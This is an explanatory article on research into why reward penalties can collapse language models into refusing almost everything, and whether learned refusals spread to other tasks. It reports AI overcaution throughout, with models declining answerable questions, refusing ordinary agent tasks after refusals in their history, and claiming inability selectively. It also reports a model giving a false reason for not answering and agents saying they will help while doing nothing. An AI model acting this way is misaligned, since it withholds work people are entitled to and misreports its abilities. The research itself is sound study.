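A penalty for wrong answers should teach a model to decline questions where its chance of being right is below the answering threshold and keep answering the rest. In some training runs, the model ends up declining nearly everything, including questions it would get right more than nine times in ten. This collapse can happen because declining everything is the fastest way to stop losing points. The collapse is hard to reverse because a model that never answers produces no right answers for training to reward.

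*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che et al.) gives the fullest explanation. It works out the mathematics, then reproduces the collapse in a real model.

### The reward and the brake weaken together

Suppose a model first decides whether to answer, and answers with probability σ(v). The number v depends on the question, and the function

σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ)

converts it into a probability. A v of 2 means that the model answers 88% of the time, and a v of −5 means that it answers 0.7% of the time.

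Let m be the average score for answering, p − λ(1 − p). With refusals scoring 0, the model's average score is σ(v) × m. Training moves v in proportion to the slope of that score, which is

σ′(v) × m, where σ′(v) = σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)).

The factor σ′(v) is the chance of answering multiplied by the chance of declining. It is largest when the model answers half the time and close to zero when the model nearly always answers or nearly always declines.

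Developers often add a brake, in the form of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual version measures the distance between the two models' probabilities with a quantity called the KL divergence. If v was v₀ at the start, the slope of this distance is σ′(v) × (v − v₀). With a brake of strength β, the total push on v is therefore

σ′(v) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

The same factor multiplies both parts. The table shows what happens for a question that loses one point on average (m = −1), with v₀ = 2 and β = 0.01.

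| v | Chance of answering | Push from the reward | Pull from the brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | −0.105 | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.250 | +0.005 |
| −5 | 0.7% | −0.0066 | +0.0005 |
| −10 | 0.005% | −0.00005 | +0.000005 |

The brake weakens as the model moves further from its starting point, when it should strengthen. The two forces balance only at v = −98, where the model would answer less than once in 10⁴² attempts.

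This doesn't matter for questions the model should decline, but the same factor also weakens the upward push on questions it should answer. At v = −10, the push is more than 5,000 times weaker than at v = 0, so an easy question whose v has fallen that low will stay there for a long time.

### What drags the easy questions down?

Che and colleagues identify three conditions for a collapse. In the kind of model they analyse, removing any one of them prevents it.

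1. Answering every question would lose points on average, because the average chance of being right is below the answering threshold.
2. All questions share one bounded readout. The model calculates v for every question with the same few adjustable numbers, from a confidence signal that stays between fixed limits.
3. Declining is a separate action that the model takes instead of answering. A model that always answers and also states its confidence has no such action to fall back on.

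Suppose λ is 4.5, which puts the threshold at 0.82, and a model is trained on 100 questions. It gets 80 hard questions right 25% of the time and 20 easy ones right 95% of the time. Answering a hard question loses 3.125 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.725. The expected total is a loss of 250 points on the hard questions and a gain of 14.5 on the easy ones.

If the model could adjust v separately for each question, v would fall for the hard questions and rise for the easy ones. Che and colleagues prove that such a model learns the right rule. But a model with a shared readout calculates something like v = a + b × s, where s is its confidence signal, between 0 and 1. Every question shares the same a, and the hard questions push it down about 17 times as strongly as the easy ones push it up.

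The model could still separate the two groups by making b large, which would give questions it is confident about a much higher v. But b grows only with the logarithm of training time, while a drops quickly at the start, so the model stops answering the easy questions long before it learns to treat them differently from the hard ones.

In a simulation with λ = 4.5 and a good confidence signal, the best policy would have answered 47% of the questions, but the trained policy answered none. With λ = 1, the same simulated model was right often enough that answering every question scored better than refusing them all, and it did not collapse into refusal.

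On hard question sets, answering everything can easily score worse than refusing everything, even when the penalty for wrong answers is mild. Che and colleagues cite AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that uses λ = 1. When it launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero.

### Why the reward curve looks healthy

Developers usually monitor a training run by plotting its average reward, which rises during a collapse. The table shows the average reward across the 100 questions above.

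| What the model does | Average reward | Easy questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | −2.355 | 100% |
| Answers 10% of questions at random | −0.236 | 10% |
| Answers 1% of questions at random | −0.024 | 1% |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0% |
| Answers only the easy questions | +0.145 | 100% |

A model that declines every question gets 94% of the possible improvement over one that answers every question. A graph of that improvement therefore looks almost the same whether the model is learning to decline everything or learning when to decline.

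The average reward also rises toward zero along a characteristic curve. Suppose all the questions share a single v, answering everything loses D points per question, and the model answers with a small probability P. Then v falls at a rate of about D × P, so P falls at a rate of about D × P². After a training time t, P is close to 1 / (D × t) and the average reward, −D × P, is close to −1/t, so ten times as much training brings the reward ten times closer to zero. Che and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, their full model follows the same law until it begins to recover.

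Developers can catch this by plotting coverage alongside the reward. They can also check whether the reward is positive, because a model that declines everything can't score above zero. If the reward climbs towards zero and levels off just below it, the model may be refusing almost everything.

### Without attempts there are no successes

Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding its own successes, so it depends on the model continuing to try. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 50 attempts. In a group of 16 attempts, there is a 28% chance of at least one success, which training can then reinforce. If the model starts declining the problem 99% of the time, that chance drops to 0.3%. Nearly all the groups without a success contain either only refusals or refusals and an occasional wrong answer, which makes refusing look better by comparison.

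Some training systems discard groups in which every attempt earned the same reward and generate new ones until the rewards differ. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't help on average for a given number of attempts, because the larger training steps require proportionally more attempts. Another common remedy, a bonus for varied behaviour, fades along with the reward because both contain the factor σ′(v).

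A model could also avoid refusing everything by getting better at the hard questions until answering every question earns more reward than refusing. But it gets no practice at answering when it refuses. In one simulation, average accuracy had to rise by 0.27 for this to work, but it rose by only 0.005 during the collapse.

### How normalisation replaces the penalty with 1

Normalisation, which means dividing by the spread of a group's rewards, can make any penalty work like λ = 1. Take a group with one answer and 15 refusals, and call the answer's reward r. The average is r/16 and the standard deviation is |r| × √15 / 16, so the answer's normalised reward is

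(r − r/16) / (|r| × √15 / 16) = +√15 or −√15, about ±3.9.

A right answer gets +3.9 and a wrong one gets −3.9, whether λ is 1, 4.5 or 100, so training favours answering whenever the model is right more than half the time. With λ = 4.5, the model should answer only when it is right more than 82% of the time, but it learns to answer a question it gets right 70% of the time, even though answering loses 0.65 points on average.

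This happens only when answers are rarer than about one per group. When they are more common, normalisation keeps the intended threshold but speeds up a collapse. For questions between the two thresholds, training therefore pushes the model to answer more when it rarely answers and less when it often does. If each question had its own v, the answer rate would settle at roughly one per group, so group size would determine how often the model abstained.

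Che and colleagues checked this by training a small decision rule on top of a frozen language model, with penalties of 1, 4 and 9. Below a certain answer rate, the size of the penalty made no difference. Increasing the group size from 64 to 256 lowered that rate by a factor of 3.8, close to the predicted 4.

Normalisation doesn't prevent collapse, because it still discourages the model from answering any question that it gets right less than half the time. The model can therefore end up both declining easy questions and answering risky ones.

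### Silencing questions the model can answer

For the main test, Che and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on short factual questions. To meet their conditions, they made 80% of the mixture hard questions, which the model got right only 15% to 35% of the time, and 20% easy ones, which it got right at least 90% of the time. The model had to begin each reply with one of two symbols, for answering or refusing, so the researchers could read its exact probability of answering. They did not normalise by the spread, so that normalisation cannot be the cause.

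They then tracked 500 other questions that the model answered well. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002.

The model could still answer the questions correctly. The researchers made it answer each one 256 times at several points in training, and it was right 94% to 97% of the time on average. Most refusal training lacks a forced-answer test like this one, which showed severe underattempting. In every run, the model's accuracy stayed reliably above the demanding threshold of 0.82 on at least 432 of the 500 questions, so it should have answered those even with the penalty it was trained on.

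The penalties on the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones. The researchers tested this with three control runs that used the same questions and the same random numbers. They removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left their brake in place. The median probability of answering the 500 questions stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three runs.

The researchers also measured how strongly the reward was still changing the model at the end of training, and found 0 in the collapsed runs and 108 in the control. The brake had almost no pull left in the collapsed runs either.

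A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B differed in that the model declined often from the start and later partly recovered. Given the option to decline, it initially answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. Within ten steps it had almost stopped answering, while the control run's answer rate rose to 93%. After about 6,000 steps of answering almost nothing, its median probability of answering returned to 1.0 and the average to 0.65, so it still declined many questions some or all of the time.

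The theory predicts late recoveries like this one. While the model refuses almost every question, b keeps growing slowly, and the few questions the model still answers are increasingly ones it gets right. Eventually those answers gain points on average, and training starts to reinforce them. But recovery can take a very long time, and the smaller model showed none in 8,000 steps. Stopping the 7B run at step 5,000 would have produced a model that refused almost everything.

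### A maze, mathematics and Minesweeper

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports collapses in three other settings. It gives a success 1 point, a safe fallback c points and an error 0. This is the usual penalty on a different scale, with λ = c / (1 − c), so the answering threshold is c.

In the maze, a small neural network (not a language model) can head for a goal or give up by walking down a clear passage to a safe square. Hitting a wall or running out of time is an error. The goal is always reachable within the time limit, so giving up is never the best possible outcome. The table shows the results of training the network with a standard method.

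| Points for the safe square | Equivalent λ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | The network stopped using the safe square and made many errors |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | It reached the goal sometimes but mostly chose the safe square |
| 0.3 or more | 0.43 or more | It always chose the safe square |

The network started with a success rate close to 0.2. It collapsed at every tested setting where heading for the goal lost points on average, which fits the condition that Che and colleagues describe. Even a penalty of λ = 0.43, less than half the usual value of 1, was enough to stop the network from practising early in training. Bonuses for varied behaviour didn't help, and the largest one caused constant errors.

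On the factual questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B stopped using an ability it already had, whereas the maze network began refusing before it had learned to solve mazes. A forced-answer test would have suggested that the network's refusals were mostly justified, since it was bad at mazes, but other training methods showed that it could have improved.

Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with c = 0.4, and by the end it abstained on every training problem. With their own training method, the same model solved 21% and abstained on 58%. The model reasons before it decides whether to answer, so a model can collapse into refusing everything even when it doesn't make that choice in its first word.

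The Minesweeper test used a 4-billion-parameter model on small six-mine boards, all of which could be solved without guessing. Revealing a mine is an error, and surviving to the last turn without clearing the board counts as a fallback. A model can therefore fall back without saying "I can't", by repeatedly choosing squares it has already uncovered, which is safe but makes no progress. With c = 0.5, equivalent to λ = 1, standard training produced a model that stopped making progress and never hit a mine or won a game. A model trained without any reward for the fallback won 67.4% of games.

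Arora and colleagues prove that the average training signal shrinks towards zero as any one outcome becomes nearly certain. Their proof doesn't assume a brake or a shared readout. The result explains why a model that refuses almost everything stays that way, but not why it moved towards refusal, since the signal also shrinks for a model that nearly always succeeds.

### Runs that stayed selective

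Similar rewards have also worked well. Wei and colleagues used λ = 1 with group normalisation, and their models refused more often without refusing everything. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of factual questions, answered without retrieved documents.

| | Right before | Wrong before | Right after | Wrong after | Declined after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 30.6 | 48.1 | 24.9 | 8.7 | 66.4 |
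| Natural Questions | 27.7 | 60.1 | 23.5 | 25.0 | 51.5 |
| HotpotQA | 24.6 | 60.7 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 64.8 |
| MuSiQue | 7.9 | 76.7 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 91.1 |

On the first three sets, the model lost few right answers and gave many fewer wrong ones. On MuSiQue, the hardest set, it declined 91% of the questions and lost more than half of its right answers, though it had very few to begin with.

Wei and colleagues also found that, during training, the share of refusals fell in groups that contained at least one right answer and rose in groups with only wrong answers and refusals. The training was therefore separating the questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, which doesn't happen when a model collapses into refusing everything.

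Che and colleagues offer three reasons why this doesn't contradict their theory. First, when λ = 1, there is no penalty for normalisation to distort. Second, carefully chosen questions or retrieved documents may make answering worthwhile on average. Third, a rising reward may be a sign that a collapse is under way.

The last two reasons don't fit the results in the table very well. The model had no retrieved documents, and before training it gave more wrong answers than right on all four sets, so answering everything probably lost points unless the training questions were much easier. After training, it scored well above zero on CRAG and HotpotQA, which a collapsed model can't do. More likely, the model's internal signals distinguished the questions well enough. The theory allows for this, because a model can escape collapse if its confidence signal has no fixed limits.

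Mohamadi and colleagues got more mixed results. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They tried six penalties from 0 to 20, without normalising by the spread or using a brake. With λ at 1, 2 or 5, the model declined 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones, and gave fewer than 2% wrong answers.

With λ = 10, the share of puzzles the model declined rose to about 90% near step 80, including 97% of the easy ones, then fell to about 40% by step 300. With λ = 20, the model declined everything. A model that declines everything earns 0 points, whereas the model trained with λ = 10 earns 0.559 points per puzzle when Mohamadi and colleagues score it with a penalty of 20. This suggests that declining everything does not suit the severe penalty, although they present it as a cautious strategy that does.

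The trouble began at about the penalty (λ) expected from the theory. The model trained without a penalty got 84% of the puzzles right and 16% wrong. At that accuracy, answering everything would gain 0.04 points per puzzle with λ = 5, but lose 0.76 with λ = 10 and 2.36 with λ = 20.

Early in training, though, about 40% of the replies ran past the length limit and counted as wrong, so answering everything must have lost points with λ = 2 and λ = 5 as well. Those runs didn't collapse, probably because the model hardly ever declined at first and had time to improve. Collapse may depend on which the model learns first, solving the problems or declining them.

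Even the successful runs may have included some underattempting. The model trained with λ = 1 solved 77.5% of the puzzles and declined 19.5%. When the researchers asked again after each refusal, up to 64 times, it solved 92.5% and got about 7% wrong. Nearly four in five of the extra answers were right, well above the threshold of one half. But the model chose when to stop declining, so it may have answered only when it happened to find a convincing solution. If it had answered on the attempts it declined, its accuracy could have been much lower.

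The language models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and the clearest test used a mix of questions that the researchers chose to produce a collapse. None of the experiments tested refusals in the model's own words. The evidence therefore shows that collapse is a real risk when most training problems are too hard given the penalty, but not how often it happens in the much larger models that companies release.

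Refusal relabelling could increase that risk. The logic-puzzle runs suggest that a model that rarely declines on its own has time to practise before refusals become common enough for training to reinforce them. Guan and colleagues add a refusal for every failure, which removes that time. Unlike their Countdown models, a model that starts out failing most of its tasks might learn to decline them before it learns to solve them.

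## Does learning to say "I can't" spread to other tasks?

There is some evidence that refusals spread beyond the tasks a model trains on, but most of it is indirect. None of the studies below trained a model on relabelled failures and then forced it to attempt other tasks it had declined.

### Reactions to a late bus

The clearest results come from training texts that contained no failed tasks. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They drew on a psychotherapy theory that people's beliefs about themselves shape how they react, what they notice and whether they try. They chose three pairs of opposite beliefs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. They use "belief" to mean only a pattern in a model's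 responses.

GPT-4o wrote the training texts. Given an event and a question such as "What went through your mind?", it wrote one reply expressing each of the six beliefs and one neutral reply, for about 343 replies per belief. Words that named a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies. The researchers then trained a separate version of each model on each belief's replies.

The first test was a questionnaire written by clinicians, which offered six replies to each situation, one per belief. The researchers looked at kinds of question the training had not covered, such as how a person copes or explains an event. The trained versions chose the reply matching their belief 31% to 41% of the time, up from an average of 16.7% before training. Versions trained on the neutral replies didn't show the same shift, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the increase.

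The second test, which is more relevant here, added "I don't know" as an option to 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions. The researchers ran it on five sets of trained versions from three of the ten models. The table shows the average probability, in percent, that each version gave to "I don't know". The first three columns of figures cover only questions that both versions got right when they had to answer.

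| | "Incapable" version | "Capable" version | Gap | Gap on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, first run | 9.8 | 3.1 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second run | 12.1 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, third run | 12.9 | 3.7 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.3 | 3.6 | 16.7 | 15.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 14.7 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 11.9 |

The "incapable" version was about three to six times as likely to choose "I don't know" on questions it could answer. That phrase appeared in only 4 of its 343 training replies, so it wasn't copying the phrase. The two versions were about equally accurate when they had to answer, so it hadn't lost knowledge either.

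The last two columns are almost the same, so the "incapable" version was no better at choosing what to decline. It answered "I don't know" more often to everything, including questions it would have got right.

However, the ratios compare two trained versions with each other, not with the original model, so part of the gap may come from the "capable" version becoming more willing to answer.

Wu and colleagues also measured how strongly each version favoured giving up on hard problems. They had expected the incapable–capable pair to differ most. The "incapable" versions favoured giving up by 9 to 21 percentage points more than the "capable" ones. The "worthless" versions favoured it by 10 to 14 points more than the "worthy" ones, and this gap was the larger of the two in four of the five sets. A model therefore seems to favour giving up when it has a negative view of itself more generally,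 even if it doesn't believe it is incapable. The test compared the probabilities of ready-made replies, so no version actually worked on a problem and abandoned it.

### How a relabelled failure differs

The "I can't" in a relabelled failure applies to only one task. The reactions in the belief experiment express a general view of oneself across many unrelated situations, so a model trained on them is more likely to generalise.

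Refusal training also usually includes tasks that the model solved. In the main belief experiment, each version of the model trained only on replies that came from one belief. When the researchers replaced some replies with neutral ones, the effect became less specific to the belief they were teaching. They also tried mixing different negative beliefs, but they didn't mix "incapable" replies with "capable" ones, the mix that would have most closely matched a dataset of refusals and correct solutions.

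However, relabelled refusals have the form that spread most in an experiment by Wu and colleagues. They presented the same sentences in four ways and measured how many percentage points the questionnaire answers moved towards the trained belief.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Thoughts of another person, "Sam" | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
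| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

At least three quarters of the effect remained when the thoughts were attributed to Sam, and at least half remained with the worksheet. A refusal such as "Sorry, I cannot solve this problem" is the model's own reply, like the sentences in the first row. Rewriting it as a report about another model would probably reduce any spread but not eliminate it. This is a guess from the questionnaire, because the researchers didn't repeat the "I don't know" test with the four presentations.

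The experiment shows that a few hundred first-person statements can change how often a model answers questions on unrelated subjects. It is much weaker evidence that "I can't solve this puzzle" would do the same.

Some of these effects occur without training. Stating the "incapable" belief in one sentence of the prompt raised the preference for giving up on hard problems by 21 to 34 points in four models, compared with stating the "capable" belief. Training had raised it by 10 to 21 points in the same models.

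### Refusals earlier in the conversation

A model can also learn to refuse from earlier refusals in the same conversation. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) filled an agent's conversation history with harmful requests, each followed by a short refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that request." They then gave the agent an ordinary task, such as checking an account balance. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that each model refused.

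| Refusals in the history | None | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 9.2 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6 | 9.2 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 4 4B | 15.7 | 20.4 | 20.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The two Llama models were the most affected, the larger only slightly less than the smaller. Qwen3-30B hardly changed. Whether refusals spread therefore depends heavily on the model, and size alone doesn't explain the differences.

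These were safety refusals, and the history contained no completed tasks that might have shown the model when to go ahead. A dataset of relabelled failures would normally contain both refusals and completed tasks. The effect also lasts only for the conversation, whereas training changes the model permanently. Still, the refusals were worded much like capability refusals, and some models also refused requests that were neither harmful nor difficult.

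In another experiment, the history showed the agent answering each ordinary task with a sentence like "Sure, I can help" and doing nothing. After 20 of these exchanges, scores on API-Bank, a test of tool use, fell from 88.0% to 65.5% for Qwen3-30B and from 78.9% to 50.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the history showed the agents completing the tasks, Qwen3-30B's score fell by only about two points and Llama-3.1-8B's rose.

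So Qwen3-30B almost never copied the refusals, but it did copy a habit of not doing the work, which counting only refusals would have missed. This result also suggests that the general problem is imitation. A model may pick up whatever pattern its examples share, whether that is saying "I can't" or something else.

Sun and colleagues also tried fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on 18,749 examples, a mix of refusals of harmful requests and successful, harmless uses of tools. The model became much safer, but its score on a test of multi-step tool use fell from 64% to 17%. They report that it largely stopped calling tools.

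This looks like a severe spread from refusals to ordinary work, even though the data included successes. But the researchers didn't train a comparison model on the harmless examples alone. Those examples may have taught a way of using tools that didn't suit the test, so the refusals may not have caused the whole drop.

### A case study of "learned incapacity"

The phrase "learned incapacity" comes from Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*. Lee studied one 86-turn conversation in Korean with an unnamed commercial model. The model readily analysed other companies and the market for recruitment software. When Lee asked for similar judgments about the model's own developer, it answered that it had no access to internal documents or that the function wasn't available.

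Lee compares this to learned helplessness and suggests that training taught the model to withhold analysis it could have provided. Refusals became more common as the conversation went on, but the questions were also moving towards the sensitive subjects, and Lee was deliberately pressing the model about contradictions in its earlier answers. Lee also classified the replies without a second person checking them.

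Nobody outside the company knows how it trained this model. The model may have said "I can't" because of a rule about discussing the developer, even though it was able to answer. The statement may also have been partly true, since a model may well lack reliable information about its developer's internal decisions. Lee makes no claim about what caused the refusals or about other models.

The model declined one subject and worked normally on others, so even on Lee's reading, the conversation isn't an example of refusals spreading to other tasks. At most, it shows that a model can claim inability selectively, and that comparing similar tasks on different subjects is a useful way to notice this.

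### Do "I can't" and "I won't" share machinery?

Research on whether the two kinds of refusal overlap inside a model builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They subtracted a model's average internal activity on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. This gave them a "direction", a pattern they could add to the model's activity or remove from it. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it largely stopped them refusing harmful ones.

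Later studies compare this safety direction with a similar one for questions the model can't answer, and find that the two overlap, but by different amounts. Son and colleagues found similarities of 0.70 to 0.79, as the first section described. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa found only 0.19 in Qwen3-4B (*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, 2026). The difference may come partly from the prompts. Son and colleagues kept only those that all their models refused or answered as intended, while Itai and colleagues chose theirs by content. The two teams also used different models and compared the directions at different layers.

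*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, by Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), reports intermediate similarities, from 0.25 to 0.68 across three models. The researchers built their abstention direction from questions whose answer is missing from the supplied text, mathematics problems with no solution, and questions based on false premises.

They then added this direction while asking the models trivia questions that the models would normally have attempted, and the models abstained on 88% to 93%. One question asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. The answer is Cleopatra, but Llama 3.1 replied that there was no record of such a person. With the safety direction, it said that it couldn't provide that information.

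To an observer, a general tendency to decline can look like the first reply, in which the model gave a false reason for not answering an answerable question. The same direction also made models hold back in open-ended conversation, so Lim and colleagues leave open whether it represents abstention specifically or a broader tendency to withhold.

Pushing the models the other way made them abstain less but also seriously weakened their safety refusals. When the researchers first removed the part that the abstention direction shared with the safety direction, safety refusals weakened much less in two models but just as much in the third. The two kinds of refusal are therefore distinct, but changing one can change the other in ways that a simple measure of overlap doesn't capture.

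These experiments change a model's internal activity directly, which is cruder than training. In the belief experiment, by contrast, the versions differed widely in how often they said "I don't know", but all of them refused 94% to 100% of harmful requests.

We would also expect safety training to affect capability refusals more than training on capability refusals affects safety refusals, based on results from Son and colleagues. They trained a simple classifier to tell prompts that call for a safety refusal from similar harmless ones, using only the model's internal activity. Without further training, it separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on the unanswerable questions was only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%.

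### Training on "I don't know" and testing on something else

The training results from Son and colleagues don't fit that expectation well. They used CRaFT to train some models on knowledge refusals alone, which is the closest evidence in this section to a test of relabelled failures. The table gives percentages for Llama-3-8B. The last column shows the share of XSTest's harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that the model refused.

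| Training | School mathematics right | Trivia right | Trivia declined | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 65.5 | 63.1 | 17.2 | 26.4 |
| Knowledge refusals | 42.3 | 51.6 | 39.7 | 59.6 |
| Safety refusals | 50.3 | 48.5 | 32.3 | 12.4 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 66.6 | 57.5 | 30.5 | 15.2 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 35.3 | 42.2 | 49.5 | 74.8 |

Training on "I don't know" more than doubled refusals of harmless prompts, which have nothing to do with gaps in the model's knowledge. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same training raised these refusals from 35% to 55%. In Gemma-2-9B, they fell from 83% to 69%, but those figures are hard to trust because the original Gemma supposedly refused more of the harmless prompts than of the unsafe ones.

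Scores on the math benchmark GSM8K also fell, by 23 points for Llama and 25 for Qwen, but only 2 for Gemma. The models may have started declining problems they could solve, or they may have attempted the problems and got them wrong. The researchers report only accuracy on this test, so we can't tell which.

Short "I don't know" replies and trivia answers might, for example, have taught the models to skip the intermediate steps that mathematics needs. Zhu and colleagues had found that fine-tuning without any refusals also made their model lose many right answers. Son and colleagues didn't compare their models with ones fine-tuned without refusals.

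The order of training affected both general ability and how far refusals spread. Llama refused three quarters of the harmless prompts when safety training came before training on knowledge refusals. In the opposite order, it refused fewer of them than the original model did, and its mathematics score recovered completely. Qwen also recovered its mathematics score in this order, and it refused 18% of the harmless prompts, compared with 66% when safety training came first.

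The recovery suggests that the models never lost the ability to do the mathematics. The safety data, from FalseReject, teach a model to refuse harmful requests but answer harmless ones that sound dangerous. Practice at answering may have undone much of the tendency to say "I don't know" that had spread from the training examples, though it could also have just restored the habit of writing out the reasoning.

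## Is "learned helplessness" the right comparison?

"Learned helplessness" describes the behaviour that people fear from refusal training, but probably not its cause. In the original experiments, dogs stopped trying after shocks they could not end. A model in refusal training can always avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by refusing.

### The dogs

*Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (Seligman and Maier, 1967) compared three groups of eight dogs. On the first day, one group received no shocks, and the other two received 64 electric shocks while strapped in a harness. Dogs in one of these two groups could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. For the other group, called "yoked", the panel did nothing, and each shock lasted as long as it had on average for the dogs that could end it. Later accounts usually describe each yoked dog as paired with a single dog from that group.

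A day later, each dog went into a box with a barrier across the middle. The lights dimmed, and a shock followed ten seconds later unless the dog jumped the barrier. Jumping also ended a shock that had already begun.

| Experience on the first day | Average failures to escape, out of 10 | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks the dog could end | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Shocks the dog could not end | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
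| No shocks | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

Since the first two groups had received about the same shocks, the shocks alone can't explain the difference. When the researchers tested the six helpless dogs again a week later, five failed every time. Yoked dogs sometimes jumped the barrier and ended the shock, but then endured the next one.

The groups were small, and the researchers had dropped two dogs that never learned to use the panel, but the main result held up. *Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) reports that about two thirds of roughly 150 dogs failed to escape after inescapable shocks, compared with about 5% of several hundred dogs without that experience.

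In a second experiment, nine dogs learned to escape in the box before they received inescapable shocks in the harness, and they still escaped well the next day. Another nine dogs also received their first shocks in the box, but jumping didn't end them, and this experience didn't protect the dogs from the effects of the harness shocks.

Maier and Seligman explain the results with a definition of control. An animal controls an outcome if some action changes the outcome's probability:

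P(outcome | action) ≠ P(outcome | no action).

For the yoked dogs, the shock was equally likely to stop whatever they did. On this account, they learned that their actions made no difference and expected the same in the box, so they tried less and were slow to notice when a jump worked.

### Control as the thing learned

In 2016, Maier and Seligman reversed this explanation. They now hold that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and that animals with control learn to overcome it. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes the evidence, which comes mostly from male rats. Long exposure to shock strongly activates certain brainstem cells that release serotonin, which produces the passivity. If the rat can end the shocks, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and dampens the activity of those cells.

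When researchers switched off that part of the cortex, rats still learned just as fast to end shocks by turning a wheel, but they were later as passive as rats that had no control. Activating the same region protected rats that couldn't end the shocks. The new account also explains why the passivity usually fades within two or three days, which is odd if the animal has learned a lasting lesson. But the account doesn't apply to female rats in the same way, because control gave them no protection even though they learned to turn the wheel equally well.

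Most of today's language models keep working on impossible tasks, so their default is to try, and training has to teach them to refuse. The idea that passivity is the default therefore doesn't apply to them.

### Helplessness as a belief about actions

Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan (2008), in *Psychiatry*, turned helplessness into a mathematical belief about how reliably an action produces the same result. Suppose someone has tried an action N times and received reward r on n of those occasions. The person's estimate of the chance of getting r next time is

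(α × B + n) / (α + N),

where B is the chance the person would have given r before any experience. The number α sets how little experience counts. If α is 0, the person expects the action to keep producing what it has produced so far. If α is very large, the person ignores past results and treats every attempt as a fresh draw. Huys and colleagues treat a large α as a belief that one has little control.

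This belief affects whether it is worth trying something new. For example, suppose a player has two pulls left and can choose between two slot machines that give 1 to 5 points per pull. The first has given 2 points twice and 4 points three times, an average of 3.2. The second is untried, so its expected score is 3.

With α at 0, the player expects the new machine to pay the same amount every time. Trying it earns 3 points on average. The player can then keep it if it paid 4 or 5 and otherwise go back to the first machine, which makes the second pull worth 3.72 on average. The total is 6.72, compared with 6.4 for pulling the first machine twice. With a very large α, every pull on either machine is worth 3, so the player learns nothing useful by trying the new one.

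The formula also separates two reasons for not acting, which matters for refusals. A person may believe that the action won't work, or may not care enough about the reward. In an experiment with 15 depressed and 17 healthy people, those who scored higher on a hopelessness questionnaire chose as if they had less control. The effect was much stronger in the second half of the experiment, after reliable slot machines had replaced erratic ones.

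However, Huys and colleagues acknowledge that an outcome can be predictable without being controllable. If every action leads to the same bad outcome, as with a puzzle that a model always gets wrong, the outcome is perfectly predictable but no action can change it.

Believing that they have little control doesn't always make people passive. In *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (2019), people with little control over rewards relied more on a reflexive tendency to act. This behavior is closer to a model guessing than to a model refusing to answer.

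### The same experiment on two copies of a model

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) repeated the yoked design with copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. Copies suit this design better than dogs because they start out identical.

The copies played a game in which they gave two answers, each either A or B. One copy in each pair had control. It received a reward 90% of the time after "B, then A" and 10% of the time after anything else. The yoked copy received its partner's rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both received a small penalty for starting with B, to represent the effort of pressing the panel.

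After 64 training updates, the copies with control had given the rewarded answer in 4,039 of 4,096 games. The yoked copies had given it in only 634. They mostly avoided the penalized first answer, much as the yoked dogs stopped pressing the panel.

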